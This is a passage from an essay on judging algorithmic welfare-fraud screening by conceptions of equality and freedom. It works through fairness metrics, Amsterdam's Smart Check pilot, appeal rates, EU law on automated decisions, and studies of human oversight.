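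Finally, a threshold may have no reason behind it. If the 90 percent in the form was simply copied from the supplier's brochure, nobody can tell whether 83 percent is a minor shortfall or a reason to stop. Yurrita and colleagues reasonably leave thresholds out of their general framework because these depend on the application, so the deployer has to set them. They add that a system with equal error rates for all groups can still be unfair if the rates are too high.

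A legal limit is a good basis for a threshold, and so is the point beyond which the city can no longer correct a mistake. Current practice is a weaker basis because it may itself need to change. Whatever the basis, the city should write down the threshold and the reason for it before the trial begins, because an official who already knows that 83 percent of recipients understood the letter can easily conclude that 80 percent is enough.

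## Equality worked through

The two officials who disagreed about the city's model each had a reasonable idea of equality. The one who checked whether nationality was an input wanted the city to apply the same rules to everyone, while the one who compared neighbourhoods wanted the burden of investigation to fall evenly. To reach a verdict, the city has to choose a conception of equality, a criterion and an indicator, and changing any of the three can reverse the verdict.

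### Four conceptions and their criteria

The oldest conception of equality, which goes back to Aristotle, is that like cases should be treated alike. The difficulty is deciding which cases are alike. Suppose two applicants have the same income and rent, but the model gives one a higher score because she moved three times last year. If moving has nothing to do with entitlement, the city has treated like cases differently. But if people who often move make more mistakes on the form, an investigator may reply that the cases are not alike.

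A complaint of this kind doesn't require anyone to be worse off. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) gives the example of a woman who claims the same pay as the men in her job. Her claim rests mainly on her doing the same work, regardless of how lower pay would affect her well-being. Similarly, an applicant whom the model flags for an irrelevant reason has a complaint even if she has enough savings to get through the wait.

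People who favour equality of opportunity accept unequal results that come from people's own choices. Arneson (1999) describes a demanding version, luck egalitarianism, in which justice aims to remove the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Applicants choose whether to declare a second job but not their nationality at birth, so the city may flag people for what they put on the form, but everyone who fills it in correctly should have the same chance of prompt payment, whatever their group.

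Equality is different from giving priority to people who are badly off. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. He compares this to breathing at high altitude, which is just as hard if nobody lives lower down. On this view, the city doesn't need to compare groups. It should first help the 250 flagged applicants who can't cover their rent, and would have the same reason to do so if every group contained equally many of them. It would still have to decide what "worse off" means. Parfit distinguishes people who are badly off now from people who are badly off over their whole lives, and an engineer who lost her job last month may be badly off only now. A benefits office can reasonably go by present need, since the rent is due now.

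In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to who gets how much. For her, equality aims to end oppression and create a community whose members stand as equals. People should not have to "grovel or demean themselves" to claim their share. The city could delay every group equally often and still fail by this standard, for instance if applicants got their money only after pleading with an investigator. Anderson also holds that equals accept an obligation to justify their actions to each other. By this view, a benefits office must at least tell the applicant the reason for the flag and respond to her answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such views relational, as opposed to distributive views, which concern shares of some good.

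Anyone who wants equal shares must say what people should have equal shares of. Sen argues that the usual answers, goods and satisfaction, leave something out. Two applicants who receive the same payment on the same day have equal goods, but one may need part of the money for taxis because she cannot walk far. To show how satisfaction can mislead, Sen imagines a disabled man who is cheerful because he expects little from life. Anyone who looked only at his happiness would give him no help. A city that surveyed flagged applicants about their distress could make the same mistake, because people who expect little from officials may report that waiting six weeks was fine. Sen proposes comparing basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, eat properly and take part in community life, though he grants that their relative weight depends on the society. This suggests recording whether applicants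 could still buy food and pay the rent.

| Conception | Criterion for the benefits city | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Like cases alike | Applications that differ only in an irrelevant respect get the same score | Changes in the score when the city alters only the nationality or the number of past addresses in a sample of files |
| Equal opportunity | Applicants with correct papers are equally likely to avoid a flag in every group | Share of correct applications that the model flags, per group |
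| Priority to the worse off | The wait does not fall on those who can least bear it | Number of flagged applicants who cannot pay for rent or food during the wait |
| Equal standing | Flagged applicants learn the reason and can answer it without pleading | Share of their explanations that receive a reasoned reply |

ECP recognises several of these ideas. Its code lists three meanings of fairness: people get what they earn according to relevant criteria, equal cases receive equal treatment, and the weaker have priority over those who benefit from institutions that produce inequality. One of its eight sample questions is about the harm that uncertainty and error margins may do to different groups, which leads fairly directly to the indicator for equal opportunity. Another is about whether the system reinforces stereotypes, which bears on equal standing. Others are about how the system's bias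 compares with that of human decisions. None of the eight covers how badly off the affected people already are, although priority for the weaker is one of ECP's meanings of fairness.

### The two legal tests

European law has separate tests for direct and indirect discrimination. The EU's Racial Equality Directive (2000), which covers social protection, sets them out for ethnic origin, and other directives use similar wording for other grounds. An organisation discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably, because of ethnic origin, than it treats or would treat another person in a comparable situation. It discriminates indirectly if an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, but some national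 laws, including Dutch law, do. A gap between nationalities can also point to a gap between ethnic groups.

The direct test resembles the idea of treating like cases alike. Removing nationality from the input fields helps but may not be enough. Only foreigners have residence permits, so a model that uses a permit's expiry date comes very close to using nationality itself.

The indirect test concerns effects, so statistics are useful evidence, but they don't decide the case, and the directive sets no percentage at which a disadvantage begins. For the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts examined the usual statistical methods. According to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's news site Cursor, she found that these methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is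 a good reason for it, which population to use for comparison, or how it affects the people at a disadvantage.

### The city's figures

Suppose the city now compares applicants who are nationals of the country (group A) with all other applicants (group B). A claim is wrong if it contains an error that changes the payment, whether or not the applicant meant to deceive. The city also has investigators check a random sample of unflagged applications to estimate how many wrong claims the model misses.

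| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong claims | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Flagged applications | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, rightly flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 360 | 180 |
| **Selection rate:** flagged, as a share of all applicants | 7.5% | 15% |
| **Precision:** rightly flagged, as a share of all flagged | 40% | 40% |
| **Detection rate:** rightly flagged, as a share of all wrong claims | 60% | 60% |
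| **False positive rate:** wrongly flagged, as a share of all correct claims | 4.7% | 10% |

The supplier could truthfully present this model as fair, since in both groups 40 percent of its flags are correct and it finds the same share of wrong claims. But an applicant in group B whose papers are in order is about twice as likely as one in group A to wait six weeks unnecessarily.

The choice of reference population matters just as much. Group B makes up 33 percent of the flagged applicants, which is more than its 20 percent share of all applicants but equal to its share of the wrong claims. It also makes up 33 percent of the wrongly flagged applicants, although it submitted only 19 percent of the correct claims.

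*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how unequal false positive rates lead to unequal penalties. In its simplest case, people with high scores get a harsher penalty than everyone else. Among people who did nothing wrong, the average penalties of two groups differ by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. For the city, this is 6 weeks × (10% − 4.7%), or about two days per applicant. That average comes from some people waiting the full six weeks needlessly. In group B, 180 people do, compared with 85 if the group had group A's false positive rate.

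### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The gap follows from an identity in Chouldechova's paper. Here *p* is a group's base rate (the share of its claims that are wrong), PPV is precision, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* claims are wrong, and the model rightly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For each right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 40 percent precision, for example, there are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 wrong flags for each right one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* correct claims gives

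FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.05/0.95 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 4.7 percent for group A and 0.10/0.90 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 10 percent for group B. Only the base rate differs. A model with equal precision and equal detection in both groups will therefore always have a higher false positive rate in the group with a higher share of wrong claims, unless it makes no wrong flags or finds no wrong claims.

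Chouldechova developed this to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. Because these rates differed, a high score that was equally accurate for both groups had to produce different error rates.

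Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

1. **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 30 percent, for example, about 30 percent really have the property that the score predicts.
2. **Balance for the negative class.** People without the property have the same average score in both groups.
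3. **Balance for the positive class.** People with the property have the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all three only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. Even nearly satisfying all three requires data that nearly fit one of those two cases. The proof holds for any method of producing scores, so it covers an experienced investigator's estimates as well as a model's.

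Sen describes a similar pattern in moral philosophy. If everyone got the same happiness from the same income, the division of income that produces the most total happiness would also make everyone equally happy. Because people differ, maximizing total happiness conflicts with making everyone equally happy.

The city can still equalise the false positive rates if it gives up something else. Suppose it sets a higher cut-off for group B, so that the model flags 165 of its members, 80 of them correctly. The other 85 are 4.7 percent of the group's correct claims, the same rate as in group A. But the detection rate in group B falls from 60 to 40 percent, while precision rises to 48 percent. The city would also be applying different cut-offs by nationality, which could lead members of group A to complain of direct discrimination.

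The city could instead flag another 409 members of group A at random. About 400 of them would have correct papers, so group A's false positive rate would also rise to 10 percent. This is absurd, and it illustrates what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection: if a change makes some people worse off and nobody better off, it is hard to see anything good in the equality it brings. An egalitarian can answer that the change is better in one respect and worse overall. But an indicator that tracks only the gap would show complete success, so the city should also report the number of people who wait.

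### One rule with two results

Using a fixed threshold also requires judgment. In 1978, US federal agencies included the four-fifths rule in their hiring guidelines. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate, this generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Selection is good for job applicants but bad for benefit applicants, for whom it means being flagged, so someone has to decide which rate to compare. In group A, 92.5 percent of applicants avoid a flag, compared with 85 percent in group B. The ratio of these rates is 85/92.5 = 0.92, so the model passes. But if the city compares the rates at which the model flags applicants, 7.5 percent in group A and 15 percent in group B, the ratio is 7.5/15 = 0.5, and the model clearly fails.

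Comparing rates of the favourable outcome is closer to the original rule, but a model can hardly fail that comparison when flags are rare. One that flagged 1 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B would still pass, at 0.81. With the ratio of flag rates, a model can fail over a tiny difference. If it flagged 0.1 percent of group A and 0.2 percent of group B, it would fail at 0.5 because of a difference of two people. For the city, the ratio of flag rates is more informative, since the flag causes the harm and 15 percent is not a tiny rate. Neither ratio distinguishes correct flags from incorrect ones.

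### Choosing a rate by the harm at stake

Since the city can't equalise everything, it could give priority to the rate that best matches the harm. The most suitable rate then depends on what a flag does to people:

- **The false positive rate** fits a harm that falls on people who did nothing wrong, such as a needless six-week wait.
- **The selection rate** fits a harm that comes with every flag, right or wrong, such as a neighbourhood's reputation for fraud.
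- **The detection rate** fits a system that offers something good. If the city used a model to find residents who are entitled to the benefit but haven't applied, the main harm would be to overlook somebody, while a wrong flag would cost little more than a letter.
- **Precision** matters when officials act on the flag itself. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about calibration. If the same score means different things in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat their members differently.

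This is a good argument for making the false positive rate the city's main indicator of equality. The rate also fits the city's original criterion, that among applicants whose papers are in order, the model flags no nationality more often than another. The model fails that criterion, with rates of 4.7 and 10 percent, and chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap in groups this large. Under the indirect test, the city would have to justify the disadvantage by weighing it against the model's aims.

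The argument's weak point is that somebody must choose which harm is most serious. A supplier whose model has equal precision will say it is misleading flags. The city should therefore choose its main rate, like its thresholds, before it sees the results, and publish the other rates alongside it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced these choices with a real model, Smart Check, which was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers and select those worth investigating. The city gave journalists its code and documents, and their investigation appeared in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the statistical analysis.

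The city began designing the system in 2019. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The developers used a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included applicants' assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

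Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal "false positive share" across groups. This share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the group, which in the benefits example is 4.5 percent for group A and 9 percent for group B. The city chose this measure because needless investigations do harm, as officials can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. It also considered equalising the share of flags that are wrong, but thought that measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

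Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth, the share of flags that are wrong. The choice of measure also affects how large the disparity looks. The false positive share, which is Amsterdam's measure, was 29 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants, but their false positive rate was 70 percent higher. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. Amsterdam's measure divides the wrong flags by all applicants, including those who deserved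 investigation, so it understates the risk to people with correct papers. However, the city can calculate it without searching unflagged files for errors.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

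To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. This weakened the link between nationality and errors in the training data. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and everyone else. The city's own bias analysis didn't cover parents.

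Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. After the city presented the plan in autumn 2021, it dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's comments. But the council stopped cooperating after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that anything would have persuaded the whole council, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. The city went ahead and informed the elected city council only in the month it had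 set for the launch.

In a 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications (from April to July according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

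More than half of the applications in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of applications. A cut-off that suited the training data was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants, and a higher one would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain, though part of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, it would have wrongly flagged women about 22 percent more often. A gap at least that large would arise about 15 percent of the time even if the model treated men and women alike.

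In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later explained that he could hardly have defended an algorithm with enormous bias. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping meant going back to the caseworkers, whose screening was also biased, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the city should have continued. The model caused more investigations without finding errors much more reliably, so it had little benefit to offset its bias. The better criticism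 is that nobody has systematically corrected the caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation was published.

### The case against metrics

The Participation Council's objection would have stood even if every rate had been equal. Fairness metrics compare how a system treats different groups, but they don't show whether the city should score all its welfare applicants in the first place. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, similarly complained that the project's many protocols had obscured political questions that no checklist can answer, such as when profiling is justified.

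There are also too many groups to check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a whole but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Even five characteristics with two values each produce 32 combinations. The pilot's 1,600 applications would average 50 per combination, with perhaps five wrong flags in each, which is too few to tell discrimination from chance.

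Weerts mainly objects to using metrics as targets. Developers often optimise a model's performance and add a constraint, such as selecting equal numbers of men and women. She points out that there are "a billion ways to achieve that", and many may have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. One such way would be to flag 409 more people at random to match group B's false positive rate.

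These objections seem right about what metrics can't do, but they don't justify working without them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The French social security agency CNAF confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam found bias in both its model and its caseworkers' decisions because it measured them, and it ended the project. Metrics are better for detecting possible unfairness than for certifying fairness. When one reveals a gap, people who know the law and the work have to find out why it exists. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accordingly recommends a team with at least a legal expert, an expert in the field and a data scientist.

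In the benefits example, they might start by reducing group B's wrong claims, which may be more common because the form is hard to follow in a second language. If a clearer form and help at the counter cut that group's wrong claims from 200 to 100, both groups would have a base rate of 5 percent. With precision still at 40 percent and detection at 60 percent, the model would flag 150 people in group B, 90 of them wrongly. The group's false positive rate would be 90/1,900, or 4.7 percent, the same as in group A. Half as many people in group B would have to wait because of a wrong flag, and nobody in group A would wait longer.

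## Freedom worked through

If a city made all 10,000 applicants wait six extra weeks, it would treat every group alike, so it would find no problem using the comparisons for equality. But the applicants would have to run their lives without the money during those weeks. Their complaint would be about freedom, which has no equivalent of the false positive rate, so the city has to build its own measures.

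ECP's code deals with freedom under autonomy, which it defines as the ability to act and decide independently. Philosophers often separate the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, freedom generally concerns the ability to act without constraints, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person are really their own. The city needs criteria for both, because a late payment limits what an applicant can do without changing what she wants, while a website can frighten her out of wanting the benefit.

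### Three conceptions of freedom

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) describes people as free in the negative sense to the degree that others don't interfere with what they do. Being unable to do something, such as jump ten feet into the air, doesn't by itself make a person unfree. Poverty is a harder case, since no law forbids a poor person to buy bread. Berlin thinks we can call that person unfree only if we believe that other people's arrangements keep them poor.

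In the benefits example this is easy to establish, because the city's own rule stops the money. After the fifth week, the law entitles an applicant with correct papers to her payment, which makes it a much weaker defense for an official to say that the city is only failing to help, not interfering with anyone.

Negative freedom concerns how far control extends, not who exercises it. Berlin accepts that a liberal-minded despot could leave people a great deal of this freedom. A city that paid everyone promptly would therefore do well by this standard, even if its officials could stop any payment whenever they liked.

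Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, objects to anyone having the power to interfere in another person's choices more or less at will, whether or not they use it. He calls this domination. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or threatening to do any of these. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker speaks freely, but only with the employer's permission.

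Pettit calls such a power "arbitrary", meaning unchecked, not unjust. An assessor can therefore find out whether anything checks a power without first deciding whether its use is fair. In the city, the fault is that applicants get no reason for a flag and cannot challenge it.

Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck" test for public decision-making. People who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think it was bad luck and not the result of hostility towards them. Pettit applies the test to whole systems of government, but it is also useful for a single flag. If the city picked 900 files by lottery, the people it picked could easily accept that they were unlucky. An applicant who learns only that her file "requires further checks" cannot tell bad luck from prejudice.

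The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious evil is subordination, which means standing as an inferior to another person. As Pettit reads him, the stronger party can end subordination by refusing to use or endorse their power. An investigator might always let applicants explain themselves, though no rule obliges her to. Her restraint may be enough to avoid subordination, but the applicants still depend on her goodwill. Pettit's standard is more useful for an assessment because the investigator may change jobs. The city should look for a right to be heard that the applicant can enforce.

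The third conception, which Berlin calls positive freedom, is the wish to be one's own master, "a subject, not an object". Raz describes what this takes in more practical terms. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three necessary conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. By this standard, the city should worry about the 300 eligible residents who never apply because they fear an investigation. Although the city has not delayed their money or flagged them, one of them may want to leave her partner but stay because she can't pay rent alone.

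Berlin distrusted positive freedom because rulers have used it to justify coercion, claiming that a person's "real" self wants what the actual person resists. An official could similarly defend the deterrent effect by arguing that people who stay off benefits are more independent and would be glad of it if they thought it through. Berlin accepts that we may sometimes know better than others what is good for them, but he rejects the further claim that they have therefore chosen it. The city should ask the 300 what they wanted instead of deciding for them.

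| Conception | Fault in the benefits example | Criterion | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of interference | Money comes late | No applicant with correct papers waits beyond the legal limit | Weeks of waiting after the fifth week |
| Absence of unchecked power | Applicants can't challenge an unexplained flag | Somebody outside the investigation team can lift a hold, and must answer any applicant who asks | Share of wrongly flagged applicants whose hold ends early because they objected |
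| Capacity to direct one's own life | Entitled residents stop applying | Fear of investigation keeps no entitled resident from applying | Share of entitled non-applicants who give this as their reason in a survey |

Correcting one fault can leave the others in place. If the city paid an advance to everyone under investigation, the money would come on time, but the flag would still be unexplained. Residents who fear a visit from an investigator might still stay away.

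### Turning ECP's questions into criteria

ECP's sample questions cover most of this ground, but many of them have no wrong answer. The city can add one to each.

| ECP's question, shortened | The city's criterion | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice:** do people know that they are dealing with AI, and what its decision means for them? | Flagged applicants know that a model picked their file and that payment has stopped | Share who can report both facts when an adviser phones in the third week |
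| **Influence:** can the individual influence the decision at any point? | Applicants can correct or explain an entry before payment stops | Share of holds that began after the applicant had at least seven days to respond |
| **Nudging:** how far does the AI steer people in a direction the organisation wants? | The application process doesn't steer entitled residents away | Difference in completed applications between two versions of the website |
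| **Withdrawal:** how far can people escape such influence? | Applicants can refuse scoring without losing time or money | Average days to payment for those who refuse, compared with the others |

The indicator for nudging needs care. Suppose the city shows a plain first page to 1,000 visitors and a page with a prominent fraud warning to another 1,000. If 620 people complete the form after the plain page and 560 after the warning, the warning has deterred about 60. Some of them may have been planning a false claim, which the warning is meant to deter. The city has to find out how many of the people who gave up were entitled, for instance by asking visitors at the start whether an adviser may call them.

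The city could let applicants withdraw from the model and enter a lottery instead. The lottery would select 9 percent of them for scrutiny, the same share that the model flags. Without it, applicants with something to hide would withdraw to avoid scrutiny. The lottery would make selection somewhat less accurate, and the city would have to monitor whether wrong claims accumulate among those who enter it.

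### A framework that starts from freedom

Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, offers policymakers a framework for assessing AI mainly by how it affects freedom. He thinks the usual approach, which the AI Act shares, concentrates on risk and neglects what AI could enable people to do. Drawing on Berlin, Sen and the philosopher Charles Taylor, he distinguishes freedom as capability, which concerns people's own ability to live dignified lives, from freedom as opportunity, which concerns external constraints and the options people actually have.

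The procedure has three stages. Policymakers first set the rules with representatives of the other groups. A wider group then discusses the system, including affected people who respond to an open invitation, experts who don't work for the developer, and interpreters who explain technical points. This group takes its topics from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as poverty, health and decent work. For each topic, it judges whether the system "clearly constrains" freedom, "clearly enables" it, or has mixed effects. Finally, the policymakers and representatives decide by these rules and publish their reasons and any disagreements.

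An outsider could check the procedure fairly easily, by looking for the open invitation, the log of arguments and the record of dissent, but the judgements are much harder to check. One panel could decide that the benefits model constrains freedom because of the six-week wait, and another that its effects are mixed because it saves public money. No observation would prove either panel wrong. Fourie intends the framework to work this way. He wants it to produce a negotiated understanding that can be read alongside risk assessments, and he rules out using it for benchmarking or certification.

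The city could still borrow from it. The topics include poverty, whereas the usual lists of AI principles have no heading for lost income. The panel could also attach to each judgement a fact that would change it, such as "mixed, but constrains if more than 20 tenants fall into arrears". Unchecked power is harder to assess this way, because an official who could stop payments but never does removes no opportunity. The panel would have to raise it under the goal on just institutions.

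### Appeals and the people who never make one

Of the city's 900 flagged applicants, 540 turn out to have correct papers. Suppose 54 of these 540 appeal the hold and 45 win, so the city pays them before the investigation ends. The city could report an appeal success rate of 45/54, or 83 percent, and present this as evidence that its safeguard works.

But the other 486 never appealed, and 9 appealed and lost although their papers were correct. Only 45 of the 540, or 8 percent, obtained a remedy. The two figures are connected:

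remedy rate = appeal rate × success rate = 10% × 83% = 8%

A high success rate can occur with almost any remedy rate. It may even be a bad sign, since it can mean that only people with overwhelming evidence dare to appeal. Suppose a clearer letter raises the number of appeals to 216, and 151 succeed. The success rate falls to 70 percent, but the remedy rate rises to 28 percent. An official who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the new letter had made things worse.

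Appeals also take time. If an appeal takes four of the six weeks, each of the 45 applicants who win avoids two weeks of waiting, or 90 weeks in total. Without appeals, the 540 applicants would have waited 3,240 weeks needlessly, so appeals prevent less than 3 percent of the waiting.

The city should also break down the appeal rate by group. If 48 of the 54 appeals came from the 360 wrongly flagged nationals and only 6 from the 180 other applicants, the rates would be 13 and 3 percent. Nationals would then be using the same formal right to appeal four times as often as the other applicants.

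All these figures depend on knowing who was wrongly flagged, so the city can calculate the remedy rate for last year but not for open cases. For a new system, it would have to run a trial or use figures from investigations that officials started by hand.

### What the law requires of human review

Most applicants won't appeal, so the city may prefer to have a person check every flag. European law requires this in some cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

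The EU's Court of Justice widened this protection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The ruling weakens the city's argument that its investigators make the real decision, since payment stops before they see the file.

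A second ruling, from February 2025, concerned explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula isn't enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result may be. For example, the city could tell an applicant that the model would not have flagged her if she had had one fewer address, provided this is true.

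### Whether reviewers correct the system

The legal safeguard depends on the quality of the reviewer's judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

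The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to return. They then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" model, which used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men, while a "fair" model left both out.

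In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose 12 times between two applicants. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 had advice from the generic model. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they picked had done. The researchers warned the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

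The warning made little difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the models. In its summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

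Human review can work much better than this. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would end up in foster care. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions but did not follow it mechanically. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in these families than in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

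The trial also suggested smaller gaps between groups of children, but most of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They simulated that comparison because legal and practical constraints prevented them from letting the algorithm decide.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the two experiments is that the reviewers had different information. The recruiters and bankers saw the same six characteristics that the generic model used, so they had little basis for correcting it. The social workers also had the details of the new allegation and discussed each case as a team. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives some further support from recruitment. On a measure of gender fairness, where higher is better, an AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their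 own and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. Recruiters searching by hand reached 0.813.

The city's investigators should therefore receive information the model doesn't have, above all the applicant's own explanation. A reviewer who sees only the score and the form is in much the same position as the recruiters.

### Measuring a reviewer's independence

One simple indicator is how often reviewers disagree with the system. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses the documented frequency of rejected recommendations to judge whether human oversight exists only in name. If 540 of the city's 900 flags in a year were wrong and reviewers cancelled none, the review would be worthless.

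A higher number is harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers check each flag before payment stops and cancel 90 of the 900. If 60 of these were wrong flags and 30 were right ones, the reviewers cancelled 11 percent of the wrong flags (60/540) and 8 percent of the right ones (30/360), which would be little better than picking files at random. The city should report both rates, because the total of 90 cancellations does not show how well reviewers tell wrong flags from right ones.

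This method requires a reliable way to tell whether each flag was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that there is often none, especially where the reviewer is supposed to protect fairness and people disagree about what is fair. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

That may be true in court, but the city can test its staff without knowing the correct answers. In a training exercise with 60 old files, it could give each file to two randomly chosen reviewers, showing one a made-up high score and the other a made-up low one. If reviewers clear 39 of the files with the low score and 24 with the high score, the score alone has changed the outcome in about a quarter of cases. Some influence is reasonable, since a reliable score contains information. But if reviewers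 follow the score even when the file clearly contradicts it, they aren't providing an independent check.

### Conversational systems

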